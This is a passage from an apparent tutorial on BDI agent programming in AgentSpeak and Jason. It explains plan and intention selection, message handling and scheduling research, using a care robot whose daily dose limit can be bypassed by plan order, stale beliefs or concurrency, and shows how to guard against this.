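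AgentSpeak does not require agents to choose plans by their order in the file. Padgham and Singh (2013) point out in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans* that the language leaves the selection rule to each implementation. The agent platforms JACK and GOAL also use file order. According to de Silva and colleagues, the choice in many BDI languages is either arbitrary or based on program order.

### How a new plan can bypass the dose limit

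Suppose the care robot has been in service for some months, and a programmer wants it to respond to pain. The programmer adds this plan at the top of the file:

```
+!dose(P) : in_pain(P)
   <- open(cabinet); take(dose); close(cabinet); hand(P);
      ?given(M); -+given(M+1).
```

The two older plans are unchanged. Ana has had four doses today and is in pain, and the nurse's software asks for another. The guarded plan is not applicable, because it requires that she has had fewer than four. The new plan and the refusal plan are both applicable, and the new plan comes first, so the robot hands over a fifth dose and correctly records `given(5)`. Someone who reviews the guarded plan will find nothing wrong with it, but its limit does not apply to other plans for the goal `dose(P)`.

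The outcome depends on where the programmer puts the new plan. The table shows what the robot does for a patient in pain:

| Order of plans in the file | Fewer than four doses given | Four doses given |
|---|---|---|
| Pain, guarded, refusal | Pain plan: gives a dose | Pain plan: gives a fifth dose |
| Guarded, pain, refusal | Guarded plan: gives a dose | Pain plan: gives a fifth dose |
| Guarded, refusal, pain | Guarded plan: gives a dose | Refusal plan: gives nothing |

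Only the last order keeps the agent within the limit, because the refusal plan's context is always true and so the pain plan never runs. If someone later narrows the refusal plan's context, say to stop it from messaging the nurse at night, the pain plan will start to run at night and the agent will break the limit.

A safer design puts the limit in a plan of its own and has every other plan go through it:

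```
+!dose(P) : in_pain(P)
   <- .send(nurse,tell,in_pain(P)); !dispense(P).
+!dose(P) : true
   <- !dispense(P).

+!dispense(P) : given(N) & limit(L) & N < L
   <- open(cabinet); take(dose); close(cabinet); hand(P);
      ?given(M); -+given(M+1).
+!dispense(P) : true
   <- .send(nurse,tell,refused(P)).
```

The order of the two `dose` plans no longer affects the limit, but the limit still depends on programmers following a convention. Jason will run a later plan that calls `open(cabinet)` directly unless a separate monitor, such as a shield, blocks it.

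### What a context can check

A context tests the agent's beliefs, so a false or outdated belief can make the wrong plan applicable. Suppose Ana presses a button on her tablet to report pain. The tablet sends a `tell` message, and the robot gains the belief `in_pain(ana)[source(tablet)]`. Because this belief came from a message rather than a sensor, it stays until the tablet withdraws it or one of the robot's plans removes it. If Ana presses the button at nine and feels better by noon, the robot will still treat her as being in pain all afternoon. With the pain plan at the top of the original file, the dose limit will also not apply for the rest of the day.

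The robot can also hold contradictory beliefs. According to Jason's FAQ, the interpreter does not check beliefs for consistency, so `in_pain(ana)` and `~in_pain(ana)` can both be in the belief base. The context `in_pain(P)` still holds in that case, because Jason stops searching once it finds a matching belief. A programmer can instead write `in_pain(P) & not ~in_pain(P)`, which fails when the agent holds both beliefs. A programmer can also replace Jason's belief revision method, which by default does nothing, with one that removes contradictions.

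A plan's context can take uncertainty into account if someone supplies a number for it. In *Tutorial 4*, another exercise for Jason programmers, an agent believes `feeling(today,good)` with the annotation `degree_of_belief(X)`, and a plan applies only if `X` is at least 0.5. When the programmer lowers `X` to 0.25, the agent prints "today is not a good day" instead of "today is a good day". The name `degree_of_belief` has no special meaning to Jason, which just compares `X` with 0.5, so the result is only as reliable as the source of `X`. A threshold like this would help with a pain sensor that reports low confidence when its readings are unreliable, but not with one that reports high confidence in wrong readings.

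### Replacing the default choice

A programmer can replace the plan selection function in Java, as with event selection. The method to override is `selectOption`, according to *Class Agent*, Jason's reference page for the class that holds an agent's beliefs and plans.

The method needs something to base its choice on. Vieira and colleagues suggest annotating each plan's label with its expected payoff and its chance of success, so that the function can apply decision theory. Suppose the medicine cabinet has both a keypad and a lock:

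```
@keypad[payoff(10),chance(0.7)]
+!open(cabinet) : keypad(cabinet)
   <- enter(code); pull(door).

@key[payoff(8),chance(0.95)]
+!open(cabinet) : have(key)
   <- turn(key); pull(door).
```

A function that multiplies the two numbers gives the keypad plan 10 × 0.7 = 7 and the key plan 8 × 0.95 = 7.6, so the robot uses the key, although the keypad plan comes first in the file. This function treats a failed attempt as worth zero, but a failure that locked the cabinet for an hour would need a negative value. The numbers are the programmer's estimates, and they stay the same even if the keypad breaks. JACK lets the agent use more recent information. When more than one plan is applicable, it creates a special goal, and a higher-level plan for that goal makes the choice. De Silva and colleagues mention a plan's past success rate as one possible criterion. Some researchers train a model to select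 plans.

Padgham and Singh object to hiding the choice of plan in a programmer's function. They were building simulations in which people who know the domain watch an agent, stop it and comment on the plan it chose. An ordinary function can compute any ranking, but the software cannot show these users why the agent preferred one plan, and they cannot adjust the ranking themselves. An accident investigator who wanted to know why the robot had chosen the key would face the same difficulty.

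Custom functions may also need updating when Jason changes. In March 2025, a doctoral student wrote to SourceForge's *jason users* mailing list that an agent with modified selection methods, written for Jason 2.6.3, gave an error under version 3.3. The method that collects relevant plans had gained a second argument. Hübner replied that the change supported plans within plans, and that he would probably change the method again. If a programmer leaves out Java's optional `@Override` marker, Java may instead accept the old method after such a change as an unrelated one that the interpreter never calls. The agent would then return to the default behaviour without warning.

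Jadex, another BDI platform, has a simpler alternative to file order. Each plan has a priority number, and the agent picks the plan with the highest, according to *Chapter 8. Plans* of the Jadex user guide. This makes the priority visible in the program. But every plan's priority is 0 by default, and Jadex breaks ties by taking the first plan in the file unless the programmer has turned on random selection. The pain plan would still bypass the dose limit if nobody had set any priorities.

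### Values that depend on the situation

A fixed priority cannot express that one plan is better in some situations and worse in others, so programmers often add conditions to a plan's context. This can turn a preference into a requirement. Padgham and Singh use the example of an agent that books travel. Its programmer prefers flying to taking the train, except for distances under 500 km, and so adds the condition `distance > 500` to the flying plan. The agent now takes the train for short journeys, as intended. But if the train is full, it cannot fall back on a flight, because the flying plan is not applicable.

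Padgham and Singh propose leaving the context to say when a plan can work, and attaching a separate description of how good it is. The description has a default value, a list of conditions with a value for each, and a function that combines the values of all the conditions that hold. They implemented this as an add-on library for Jadex. Their travel example has these values:

| Plan | Default value | Value under particular conditions |
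|---|---|---|
| Fly | 5 | 2 if the airline's rating is below 2 stars; 7 if it is above 4; −10 if there is a volcanic ash warning |
| Train | 3 | 8 if the distance is under 500 km |

For a journey of 300 km, the train scores 8 and a flight with a five-star airline scores 7, so the agent tries the train first. The flight remains applicable, so the agent can try it if the train is full. The conditions can use the plan's variables, so the agent can also score two uses of the same plan differently. For example, a flight with a one-star airline scores 2. The method cannot directly express a rule such as "the higher the rating, the better", so the programmer has to divide the ratings into ranges and give each range a value.

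The combining function matters when several conditions hold at once. For example, on an 800 km journey with a five-star airline during an ash warning, two of the flying plan's conditions hold, with values 7 and −10, while the train has its default value of 3. If the function takes the maximum, flying scores 7 and the agent books the flight despite the ash. If it adds the two values, flying scores −3 and the agent takes the train. Padgham and Singh mention both functions as reasonable and let the developer supply one. The maximum is the wrong choice for a warning about danger, because any favourable condition can override the warning.

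Adding the values does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a designer gives the care robot's dose plan a default value of 5, adds 9 if the patient is in pain, and subtracts 10 if the patient has reached the daily limit. The refusal plan has a value of 1. For a patient in pain who has reached the limit, the dose plan scores 5 + 9 − 10 = 4, which is higher than the refusal plan's score, so the robot gives another dose. Padgham and Singh's argument against extra conditions applies to preferences, which the agent should be able to set aside when its first choice fails. A dose limit should stay in the plan's context, so that the agent cannot choose the plan once the patient has reached the limit, however high the plan would score.

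Padgham and Singh suggest that where a failed attempt has bad consequences, the agent could choose nothing if every option's value is below some threshold. In Jason, a custom `selectOption` method can decline all the options. Jason then reports a failure of type `no_option`, which the programmer can write a plan to handle.

### Probabilities, preferences and social expectations

Other researchers have changed more than the ranking. AgentSpeak(XL), which Bordini and colleagues published in 2002, uses a decision-theoretic scheduler. As de Silva and colleagues describe it, programmers state the utilities and deadlines of goals and mark which plans help or hinder each other. The scheduler then works out which goals to pursue, which plans to use and in what order. It can therefore account for a plan that is good on its own but interferes with another, though programmers have to specify all of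 these relations by hand.

*A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) describes an agent that makes decisions while uncertain about the state of the world. These decisions are modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, and a planner computes a policy, a rule for what to do next, that maximises the expected reward. This planning is slow, so the agent looks for a stored plan first. It starts with plans that designers wrote for its current intentions. If there are none, it searches the policies it computed earlier and reuses the one whose probabilities are most similar to the current ones. If none is similar enough, it computes a new policy, carries it out and stores it.

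This agent can act in situations that no programmer wrote a plan for, which the care robot cannot do, but its designers no longer know all of its options. Reusing a stored policy is also risky, because a policy that was best when the robot thought a patient 5 per cent likely to be allergic may be a bad one at 15 per cent. The more harm a mistake could do, the more similar the two situations should be before the agent reuses a policy.

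A plan can also be better for one person than for another. Padgham and Singh discuss earlier work in which users state preferences about the effects of plans or the resources that plans use. A patient who hates being woken could state this once, and the agent would give a lower rank to every plan that involves waking them. But these preferences cannot depend on the current situation, so the patient could not add an exception for emergencies. Other designs rank plans by ethical rules.

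*Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems* (2019) adds other people's expectations to the choice of plan. A social practice is a routine that people in some setting share, such as the way a ward hands over from the night shift to the day shift. In the Jason program, a plan called `metaDeliberate` lists all the practices whose requirements currently hold and which the agent has not completed. The agent keeps to its current practice if that practice is still on the list. Otherwise, the selection rule takes the first one, so order matters here too. Keeping to the current practice helps people nearby predict what the agent will do next.

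### Beliefs, goals and plans from other agents

Other agents can influence the choice of plan by sending messages. In the formal rules of Vieira and colleagues, a message contains an identifier, the sender's name, its type and its content. The table shows what the main types do once the agent has accepted them, where `id` is the sender and `PLs` is a set of plans:

| Message | Formula | Effect on later choices |
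|---|---|---|
| `tell` | `bs′ = bs + b[id]` | Adds a belief that can make a context true or false |
| `untell` | `bs′ = bs − b[id]` | Removes the sender as a source, and the belief too if it has no other source |
| `achieve` | `C_E′ = C_E ∪ {⟨+!at, ⊤⟩}` | Adds a goal for which the agent will look for a plan |
| `tellHow` | `ps′ = ps ∪ PLs` | Adds plans to the library |
| `untellHow` | `ps′ = ps \ PLs` | Removes plans from the library |
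| `askHow` | `PLs = {p : (p, θ) is in RelPlans(ps, te)}` | None; the agent sends back all its plans for the event `te` |

A stranger can get past the dose limit in the original guarded plan with two messages. The plan's context is `given(N) & limit(L) & N < L`, which holds if *any* combination of matching beliefs makes it true. Suppose the robot has given four doses and a stranger sends it a `tell` message containing `given(0)`. The robot now has two beliefs about the count, `given(4)[source(self)]` and `given(0)[source(stranger)]`. Jason checks both, and the plan is applicable because 0 is less than the limit of 4. The stranger then sends an `achieve` message containing `dose(ana)`. Sending `limit(100)` instead of `given(0)` would also work. A stranger who doesn't know which beliefs to send can get the plans and their contexts with an `askHow` message.

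A `tellHow` message is even more direct, since the stranger can send a plan for `+!dose(P)` that has no conditions. Whether the robot would use it depends on its place in the file order. The formal rule does not determine this, because it treats the plan library as an unordered set. If the new plan goes at the end, the refusal plan comes first and the new one never runs. But the stranger can delete the refusal plan with `untellHow`. Vieira and colleagues also note that their rules do not record where a plan came from, so the agent cannot consider this when choosing. Jason does record it, as an annotation on the plan's label, and a custom `selectOption` method could reject every plan that did not come from the agent's own program.

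The social acceptance function, `SocAcc`, is the first defence against all of this, because it can reject a message before it has any effect. Williams calls it "a sort of spam filter" and notes that users typically customise it. It can apply different tests to different types of message. Vieira and colleagues suggest checking whether the sender of a `tell` message is a relevant source of information, and whether the sender of an `achieve` message has enough power over the receiver. For the care robot, a sensible function would accept `tell` from the nurse and the tablet, accept `achieve` only from the nurse, and reject `tellHow` and `untellHow` from everyone.

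The permissive default in the 2007 manual would let all of the stranger's messages through. The current reference page still lists `socAcc` as a method that programmers can override, but does not state what the default version returns, so a developer should not assume that it has become stricter. The page also lists `killAcc`, which returns true if the agent accepts being shut down by another named agent. Programmers can override this method too, so they could write the same class that protects the robot from a stranger's requests to refuse a shutdown request from the robot's supervisor.

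### Accepting a dose request only from the nurse

Source annotations provide a second defence, inside the plans. The following version of the guarded plan gives medicine only at the nurse's request, and relies only on the robot's own count and limit:

```
+!dose(P)[source(S)]
   : S == nurse & given(N)[source(self)]
     & limit(L)[source(self)] & N < L
   <- open(cabinet); take(dose); close(cabinet); hand(P);
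      ?given(M)[source(self)]; -+given(M+1).
```

The trigger matches a request from anyone and sets `S` to the sender's name. The context then checks whether that name is `nurse`. If a stranger asks, this plan is not applicable, so the robot uses the refusal plan and tells the nurse. The stranger's `given(0)` no longer helps, because its source is not `self`.

A hospital may want a list of authorised staff instead of a single name. The plan's context must then replace `S == nurse` with `authorised(S)[source(self)]`, or name the agent that manages the list in place of `self`. Without the source annotation, a stranger can become authorised by sending a `tell` message with `authorised(stranger)`.

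For a riskier drug, the programmer could require two people to agree. Vieira and colleagues define when a belief with sources follows from the belief base `bs`:

```
bs ⊨ at1[s11,...,s1n]  if and only if
   some at2[s21,...,s2m] in bs satisfies
   (i)  at1θ = at2 for some most general unifier θ, and
   (ii) {s11,...,s1n} ⊆ {s21,...,s2m}
```

Condition (i) is the usual matching of variables, and condition (ii) requires the belief to have every source the plan names. Suppose a plan's context contains `prescribed(P,D)[source(doctor),source(pharmacist)]`, where `D` is the drug. If only the doctor has reported `prescribed(ana,morphine)`, the context fails. Once the pharmacist reports the same thing, the belief has both sources and the context can hold. If the pharmacist reports a different drug, the robot has two beliefs with one source each, and neither is enough. If both have reported morphine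 and the doctor later sends `untell`, the belief loses a source and the plan stops being applicable.

The rule counts names but doesn't test whether the two sources are independent, so a pharmacist's system that copies the doctor's entry would satisfy it. Vieira and colleagues also leave out nested sources, which would record that the nurse heard something from someone else, so a rumour the nurse passes on has the same status as something the nurse saw. The names are also only as reliable as the software that delivers the messages. In the formal rules, that software fills in the sender's name, so an agent cannot send a message under someone else's name, but a real network has to enforce this.

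The formal rules also differ from the Jason interpreter. The rule for `tell` attaches the sender's name to the new belief, but the rule for `achieve` attaches nothing to the new goal. Under the rules as printed, the nurse-only plan would have no sender to check. The interpreter does record the source of a goal, so the plan works in practice, but a proof about it would need a corrected rule.

Jason labels a subgoal from the agent's own plans with `source(self)`, whoever made the original request. Suppose the robot also has this plan:

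```
+!care(P) : true <- !dose(P).
```

When the nurse asks for `care(ana)`, the subgoal `dose(ana)` has the source `self`, so the nurse-only plan does not apply. A programmer may fix this by changing the test to `(S == nurse | S == self)`, where the bar means "or". The nurse's request then works, but so does a stranger's, because the plan for `care` applies to requests from anyone. To block strangers' requests, the programmer has to check the sender in every plan that can lead to a dose, or pass the original sender's name down with each subgoal.

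## How does the agent choose which intention to run next?

A request that passes these checks becomes an intention, and the robot may already have several others in progress. In each cycle, the intention selection function, `S_I`, picks one of them to run. The default rule is round robin, in which, according to Jason's guide to concurrency, the intentions take turns and run one step per turn. If ten intentions are ready to run, a plan with six steps takes about 60 cycles instead of six. Every intention makes progress, but cleaning the floor gets as many turns as responding to a fall.

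JACK also offers a first-in-first-out (FIFO) queue. The agent works on the oldest intention until that intention finishes or has to wait for something. An intention that has to wait goes to the back of the queue. Leask and Logan, in *Programming Deliberation Strategies in Meta-APL*, compare round robin with a stricter rule that makes the agent complete one intention before it adopts another. The strict rule keeps plans from undoing each other's work, but a new goal has to wait until the current one is finished. Round robin lets the agent deal with a short, urgent task during a long one, but its plans are more likely to interfere with each other. Leask and Logan conclude that no single rule is best in every situation.

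A Jason programmer can write a replacement for `S_I` in Java, as with the other selection functions. Leask and Logan object that someone who reads only the agent program then cannot tell how it will run. Their language, meta-APL, lets programmers write the scheduling rules in the same language as the plans.

### How two requests lead to five doses

In the cycle-by-cycle example, a second request passed the limit test before the robot had recorded the first dose, so Ana got five doses, which the robot counted correctly. The robot can also miscount. Suppose Ana has had three of her four doses, and the nurse and the doctor each ask the original care robot to give her a dose.

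The table shows what the robot records, depending on when the doctor's request starts. The results hold if each action succeeds within its turn, opening an open cabinet or closing a closed one does no harm, and the nurse's intention runs first in each round.

| Round | Nurse's request | Doctor's request, if it starts in round 1 | Doctor's request, if it starts in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `open(cabinet)` | `open(cabinet)` | |
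| 2 | `take(dose)` | `take(dose)` | |
| 3 | `close(cabinet)` | `close(cabinet)` | |
| 4 | `hand(ana)` | `hand(ana)` | `open(cabinet)` |
| 5 | `?given(M)`, so `M` is 3 | `?given(M)`, so `M` is 3 | `take(dose)` |
| 6 | `-+given(4)` | `-+given(4)` | `close(cabinet)` |
| 7 | | | `hand(ana)` |
| 8 | | | `?given(M)`, so `M` is 4 |
| 9 | | | `-+given(5)` |
| Final count | | 4 | 5 |

If the doctor's request starts in round 4, the count is correct and shows that the robot has exceeded the limit. If it starts in round 1, both intentions read the count before either changes it, so both write 4 and one dose goes uncounted. If it starts in round 2, the nurse's intention closes the cabinet just before the doctor's intention runs `take(dose)`, so that action fails.

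A lost count can also cause an overdose hours later. Suppose Ana has had only two doses when the two requests arrive together. Giving her two more is within the limit, but the robot records three doses instead of four. When someone asks for a dose that evening, the guarded plan still applies, and the robot gives Ana a fifth. An investigator who looks only at the evening's events will find a single request that the robot handled correctly.

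Replacing round robin with a FIFO queue would correct the count but not prevent the overdose. The last two steps of the plan involve no waiting, so the agent would run them back to back and the count would reach 5. But Jason would still have chosen the doctor's plan while the count was 3. Leask and Logan's strict rule also prevents the overdose, because the agent adopts no plan for the doctor's request until it has recorded the nurse's dose.

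The same hazard can arise inside a single plan. Jason's `|&|` operator alternates between two parts of a plan and continues when both have finished. The `|||` operator continues when one part has finished and drops the other, which could leave a cabinet open. *An Operational Semantics for True Concurrency in BDI Agent Systems* (de Silva, 2020) requires that neither of two simultaneous branches add a belief that the other checks or adds. This is a useful test here, and two copies of the dose plan fail it because each both checks and changes `given`.

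### Keeping the check and the record together

If a programmer labels a plan `atomic`, Jason runs no other intention until that plan finishes. The plan's subgoals are atomic too. The example in the concurrency guide is a plan that reads a number and writes back an updated one, as the care robot does with its count.

Labelling the whole dose plan `atomic` would prevent the lost count, but it might not prevent the fifth dose. The guarantee in the guide covers only the running of intentions, so an interpreter might still choose plans for new events while the atomic plan runs. It would then test the doctor's request against a count of 3, hold the chosen plan back, and run it after the atomic plan finishes. The programmer can avoid this risk by testing the limit inside the atomic plan as well as in the context.

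The label also makes the robot less responsive. Suppose opening the cabinet takes 3 seconds, taking the dose 5, closing the cabinet 3, and walking to Ana and handing her the dose 30. If another patient falls just after the robot starts, the robot does not begin to respond for 41 seconds. The other intentions stay blocked even while the robot waits for an action to finish, because the plan is still running. If the door jams and the action never returns a result, the robot stops doing anything, including calling for help.

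Leask and Logan point out that it is hard for a programmer to find every set of steps that needs this protection. For example, the pain plan from the previous section would need the label too. They also point out that using the label too often can make an agent unacceptably slow to respond. The label has no effect outside the agent, so a second robot with its own count could still give Ana another dose.

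Recording the dose before handing it over, by moving `?given(M); -+given(M+1)` to the start of the plan, shortens the dangerous period but does not remove it. The nurse's intention looks up the count in one turn and changes it in the next, and the doctor's request can pass its test in between. If nine other intentions are waiting, there may be nine cycles between the two steps.

Combining the two ideas works better. The robot reserves a dose in a short atomic plan and then carries out the slow actions in an ordinary one:

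```
+!dose(P) : given(N) & limit(L) & N < L
   <- !reserve; open(cabinet); take(dose);
      close(cabinet); hand(P).

@reserve[atomic]
+!reserve : true
   <- ?given(N); ?limit(L); N < L; -+given(N+1).
```

Both requests may still pass the test in the first plan's context. But the nurse's intention then raises the count to 4, so `N < L` fails when the doctor's intention reaches it, before the robot has opened the cabinet. The other intentions wait for only four short steps.

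The robot now counts doses when it reserves them, so the count will be too high if it then drops the medicine or finds Ana asleep. It may then refuse a dose that she should have, which is usually the safer mistake but still harms her if she needs the drug. A programmer could write a plan that cancels the reservation when something goes wrong. That plan must run only if Ana did not get the medicine, and a failure report from `hand(ana)` may not prove that.

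A third approach is to let one request sleep until another has finished. The internal action `.suspend` stops an intention until another intention calls `.resume`. Jason's page of programming patterns uses the two in a "queued singleton", which looks like this for the care robot:

```
+!dose(P) : not .intend(dose(_))
   <- !dispense(P); !!resume(dose(_)).
+!dose(P) : true
   <- .suspend; !!dose(P).
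+!resume(G) : true
   <- .resume(G).
```

The context `not .intend(dose(_))` holds only if the robot is not already working on a dose. The robot therefore uses the second plan for the doctor's request, and that intention waits until the nurse's dose is finished. The robot can still respond to a fall during the wait. The doctor's intention then sets the goal again. The limit is in the plans for `dispense`, as in the safer design from the previous section, so the robot now compares 4 with 4 and refuses.

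With this pattern, if `!dispense(P)` fails, the plan never reaches its last step, and the suspended requests stay suspended unless the programmer has written a plan to handle the failure. The requests may also resume in an unexpected order. In the Jason page's example, six goals numbered 0 to 5 run in the order 0, 4, 5, 2, 3, 1. The page also describes a race in a related pattern, where one plan resumes another. If `.resume` runs before the other plan has reached `.suspend`, that plan suspends afterwards and nothing resumes it. The first plan can avoid this by waiting until the other is suspended, but it may then wait forever if the other goal never arrives.

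All these remedies require the programmer to know which plans conflict. Ricci (2016), in *Conflicting goals in agent-oriented programming*, proposes that programmers declare conflicts between goals and that the agent handle them at run time. Declaring a conflict between two `dose` goals would hold back only those two, but the programmer would still have to foresee the conflict.

### Working out conflicts from the plans

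Other researchers have tried to make the agent find the conflicts itself. Most of them represent each intention as a goal-plan tree. The root is a goal, its children are the plans that could achieve it, and the children of each plan are its actions and subgoals. To achieve a goal, the agent must complete every step of one of the plans under it.

The trees also record each step's preconditions (what must be true before it runs) and postconditions (what it makes true). Two intentions interfere when a step in one destroys a condition that a later step in the other requires. For example, `open(cabinet)` lets the robot take a dose, but another intention can close the door before the robot takes it.

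Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff published a method for detecting such interference in 2003. Yao and Logan describe it in *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*. Before the agent runs, software passes the conditions up each tree and works out which effects a goal will definitely have and which it may have. For example, if both plans for a goal close the cabinet, the goal will definitely close it. When the agent is about to adopt a subgoal, it compares these summaries with the conditions that its other intentions currently rely on. If the subgoal would make one of those conditions false, the agent delays the subgoal until the condition is no longer needed.

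Delaying whole plans is not always enough. Yao and Logan give the example of a Mars rover with two plans. In one, the rover collects a rock sample and then analyses it, which overwrites its data buffer. In the other, it compresses an image held in that buffer and then turns to transmit it, which leaves it out of position to collect the sample. If the rover completes the rock plan first, it loses the image, and if it completes the image plan first, it can't collect the rock. There are six ways to order the four steps while keeping each plan's steps in sequence. Both plans succeed in the four orders where the rover collects the sample and compresses the image before doing anything else. Round robin happens to produce one of these. Making either plan atomic would leave only one of the four, and making both atomic would leave none.

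The dose limit poses a different problem for these methods, because they protect only conditions that someone has attached to goals, plans or actions. In the original program, the limit is a condition for choosing the plan. Unless the programmer also makes it a precondition of `hand(P)`, the software will not treat the second dose as a conflict.

### Choosing the intention most likely to get stuck

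An intention can also fail because the world changes. Waters, Padgham and Sardina (2014), in *Evaluating Coverage Based Intention Selection*, tested a rule that favours the most vulnerable intentions. It measures vulnerability by coverage, the share of possible situations in which the agent has a plan it can use. In their example, a goal has two plans, each applicable in half of all situations. One has subgoals with coverage of 0.5 and 0.875, and the other has a single subgoal with coverage of 0.75. The coverage of the goal is therefore:

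```
0.5 × 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59
```

The rule runs the intention with the lowest coverage while that intention can still run. It also skips any intention whose next subgoal has no applicable plan, unless this is true of every intention. Waters and colleagues then added only this check to FIFO and round robin, to see how much of the benefit came from it.

They generated 100,000 tests, each with ten intentions. Every tree was five goals deep and had two goals for which the agent lacked a plan in some situations. Whenever the agent set a subgoal, each condition in the simulated world had a certain chance of being drawn again at random. The table gives the average share of intentions that the agent completed:

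| Rule | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 82.5% | 95.1% |
| Round robin | 72.8% | 90.9% |
| Lowest coverage first | | 96.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the check. It raised FIFO's success rate by 48 percentage points in the most changeable worlds, with coverage of only 0.1. Ranking intentions by coverage added little on average, though it helped more when plans were fragile and the world changed quickly. In Jason, the check would belong mainly in the event selection function, because `S_I` cannot choose an intention with an unanswered subgoal.

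The check works by making the agent wait instead of failing, and the test conditions favoured waiting. None of the goals had a deadline, and a condition that had become false could become true again at the next random draw. By contrast, an empty cabinet in a hospital stays empty until someone refills it. Waters and colleagues acknowledge that waiting can be the wrong choice, as when an agent shutting down a malfunctioning nuclear reactor should abandon a blocked approach and try another. They suggest a priority scheme under which the agent never pauses an urgent intention.

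### Searching through possible schedules

Yao and Logan's own scheduler, published in 2016, looks further ahead. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible sequences of moves and estimates their value by playing them out at random. At the start of a search, the tree contains only the present state of the world and of the agent's intentions. The scheduler then repeats four operations:

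1. It moves down the search tree to a state that it has not yet explored further. At each branch it uses a formula that balances good results so far against how seldom it has tried that branch.
2. It adds a new state for every step that some intention could take next.
3. It picks one of these new states at random and simulates ten random ways of continuing from there. Each simulation ends when the agent has achieved all its goals or no step is possible. The scheduler keeps the best result.
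4. It passes that result back up to the states that led there.

After 100 repetitions, the agent takes the step that leads to the best result. A result is better if the agent achieves more goals. The scheduler breaks ties by fairness, which Yao and Logan define as `1/v`, where `v` is the variance in the time that successful intentions take:

```
v = Σ (ri − r̄)² / n
```

Here `ri` is the time intention `i` took, `r̄` is the average time, and `n` is the number of intentions. If the world changes quickly, the scheduler checks coverage before fairness.

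Yao and Logan compared their scheduler with the other methods on generated sets of ten intentions. The table shows the average number of goals achieved out of ten. "Summaries" is the 2003 approach, and "coverage" is the version of the coverage rule that can interrupt an intention:

| Test | FIFO | Round robin | Summaries | Coverage | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static world, two plans for every goal | 10 | 2.82 | 9.72 | | 10 |
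| Static world, 75% chance that a goal has only one plan | 7.36 | 2.12 | 8.52 | | 10 |
| About one change every five cycles | 8.92 | 2.24 | | 8.88 | 9.82 |
| About two changes every cycle | 3.28 | 1 | | 8.56 | 9.08 |

Round robin does much worse here than in the tests by Waters and colleagues because Yao and Logan made all ten intentions depend on the same 20 conditions, so one intention's steps often undid another's work. Round robin, Jason's default, would do better on a robot whose jobs seldom overlap. But it also did badly in a less artificial test, in which Yao and Logan simulated a lift with ten passenger requests. It delivered 1.1 passengers on average, because it kept sending the lift elsewhere before people could get in or out. FIFO and tree search both delivered all ten, and tree search spread the waiting much more evenly.

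The search took 35 milliseconds to schedule ten intentions with 150 actions. That is fast enough if a cycle takes a tenth of a second, but the agent has to repeat the search whenever its beliefs change. Programmers also have to specify the preconditions and effects of every action, which Jason does not otherwise require. In *Intention Progression using Quantitative Summary Information*, Yao, Alechina and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation at run time by estimating the likelihood of conflicts beforehand.

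The scheduler chooses plans as well as intentions, so using it would change how the care robot's program works. When Ana has had three doses, the dose plan and the refusal plan both apply, and the robot chooses the dose plan only because it comes earlier in the file. A scheduler that treats both plans as ways to achieve `dose(ana)` would ignore that order and might choose the refusal, which takes one step and cannot conflict with anything. Before using the scheduler, the programmer would have to restrict the refusal plan to cases where the limit applies.

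### The intention progression problem

The choice of plan and the choice of intention affect each other, so researchers now often treat them as one problem. Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2017), in *Progressing Intention Progression*, call it the intention progression problem. The agent has a set of goal-plan trees, `T`, and a set of pointers, `S`, which mark the current step in each tree. A policy, `Π`, picks the pointer to advance in each cycle. The problem is to find a policy that no other policy beats:

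```
Π(T, S) = si, and there is no Π′ such that
   U^Π′(T, S) > U^Π(T, S)
```

The utility function `U` scores the outcome of following a policy. Logan and colleagues don't specify it, because the best outcome depends on the application. They suggest counting the goals achieved, perhaps with extra weight for fairness, priorities or deadlines. They also proposed a contest for researchers to compare their solutions, and choosing the utility function was one of the main tasks in writing its rules.

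Later work drops some of the simplifying assumptions in Yao and Logan's scheduler, such as the assumption that the agent knows the true state of the world. *Intention Progression under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a tree-search scheduler for agents that are unsure whether a condition holds, and reports that it can achieve the agent's goals even under considerable uncertainty. This would help the care robot with a doubtful reading of whether the cabinet is open, but not with the lost dose, because the robot treats its count as certain.

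Another assumption is that no other agent is acting. *Multiagent Intention Progression with Reward Machines*, from 2022, describes a scheduler that predicts what other agents will do from a high-level description of their tasks, without access to their programs. Two robots that share a medicine cabinet could use such predictions to stay out of each other's way, but they would still need a shared count to stay within any limit that applies to both of them together.

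The early schedulers also handled only goals that the agent achieves once. A maintenance goal is a condition that the agent should keep true, such as having enough charge in its battery. The usual Jason pattern, `-g <- !g`, sets the goal of restoring `g` after the agent has stopped believing it, which may be too late. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) added such goals to the scheduling problem. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (Yao, Alechina and Logan, 2024) allowed goals to reach a state while respecting a condition on the way, such as travelling to a place without exceeding a gradient of 5%. A programmer could express the dose limit in this form.

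The reactive rules in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* also affect the order of steps. An external change in beliefs can trigger a rule in every running intention, and the agent puts the rule's steps before that intention's next step. If a nurse reports having just given Ana her medicine, a rule in the dose plan could make the robot put its own dose back. In ordinary Jason, the report would start a separate intention, which would compete for turns with the one about to hand over the dose.

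Even a perfect solution to the intention progression problem would be only as safe as its utility function. If `U` counts completed requests, a fifth dose adds one to the score, just as a fourth does. If `U` also subtracts points for an overdose, enough completed requests could still outweigh the penalty, as with the scores for plans. It is safer to make the limit a precondition of handing over medicine, so that no schedule can include a dose beyond it, or to use a separate monitor. Ferrando and Cardoso (2025), in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, combine intention selection with shields, which can suspend an intention for safety reasons.

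Yao and Logan's scheduler also takes the agent's top-level goals as given. It can work out how to fit a stranger's request for medicine around the nurse's requests, but not whether the robot should have accepted the stranger's request. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes this earlier step, the filtering of intentions, as underexplored in research that applies machine learning to BDI agents.

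## What happens when a plan fails?

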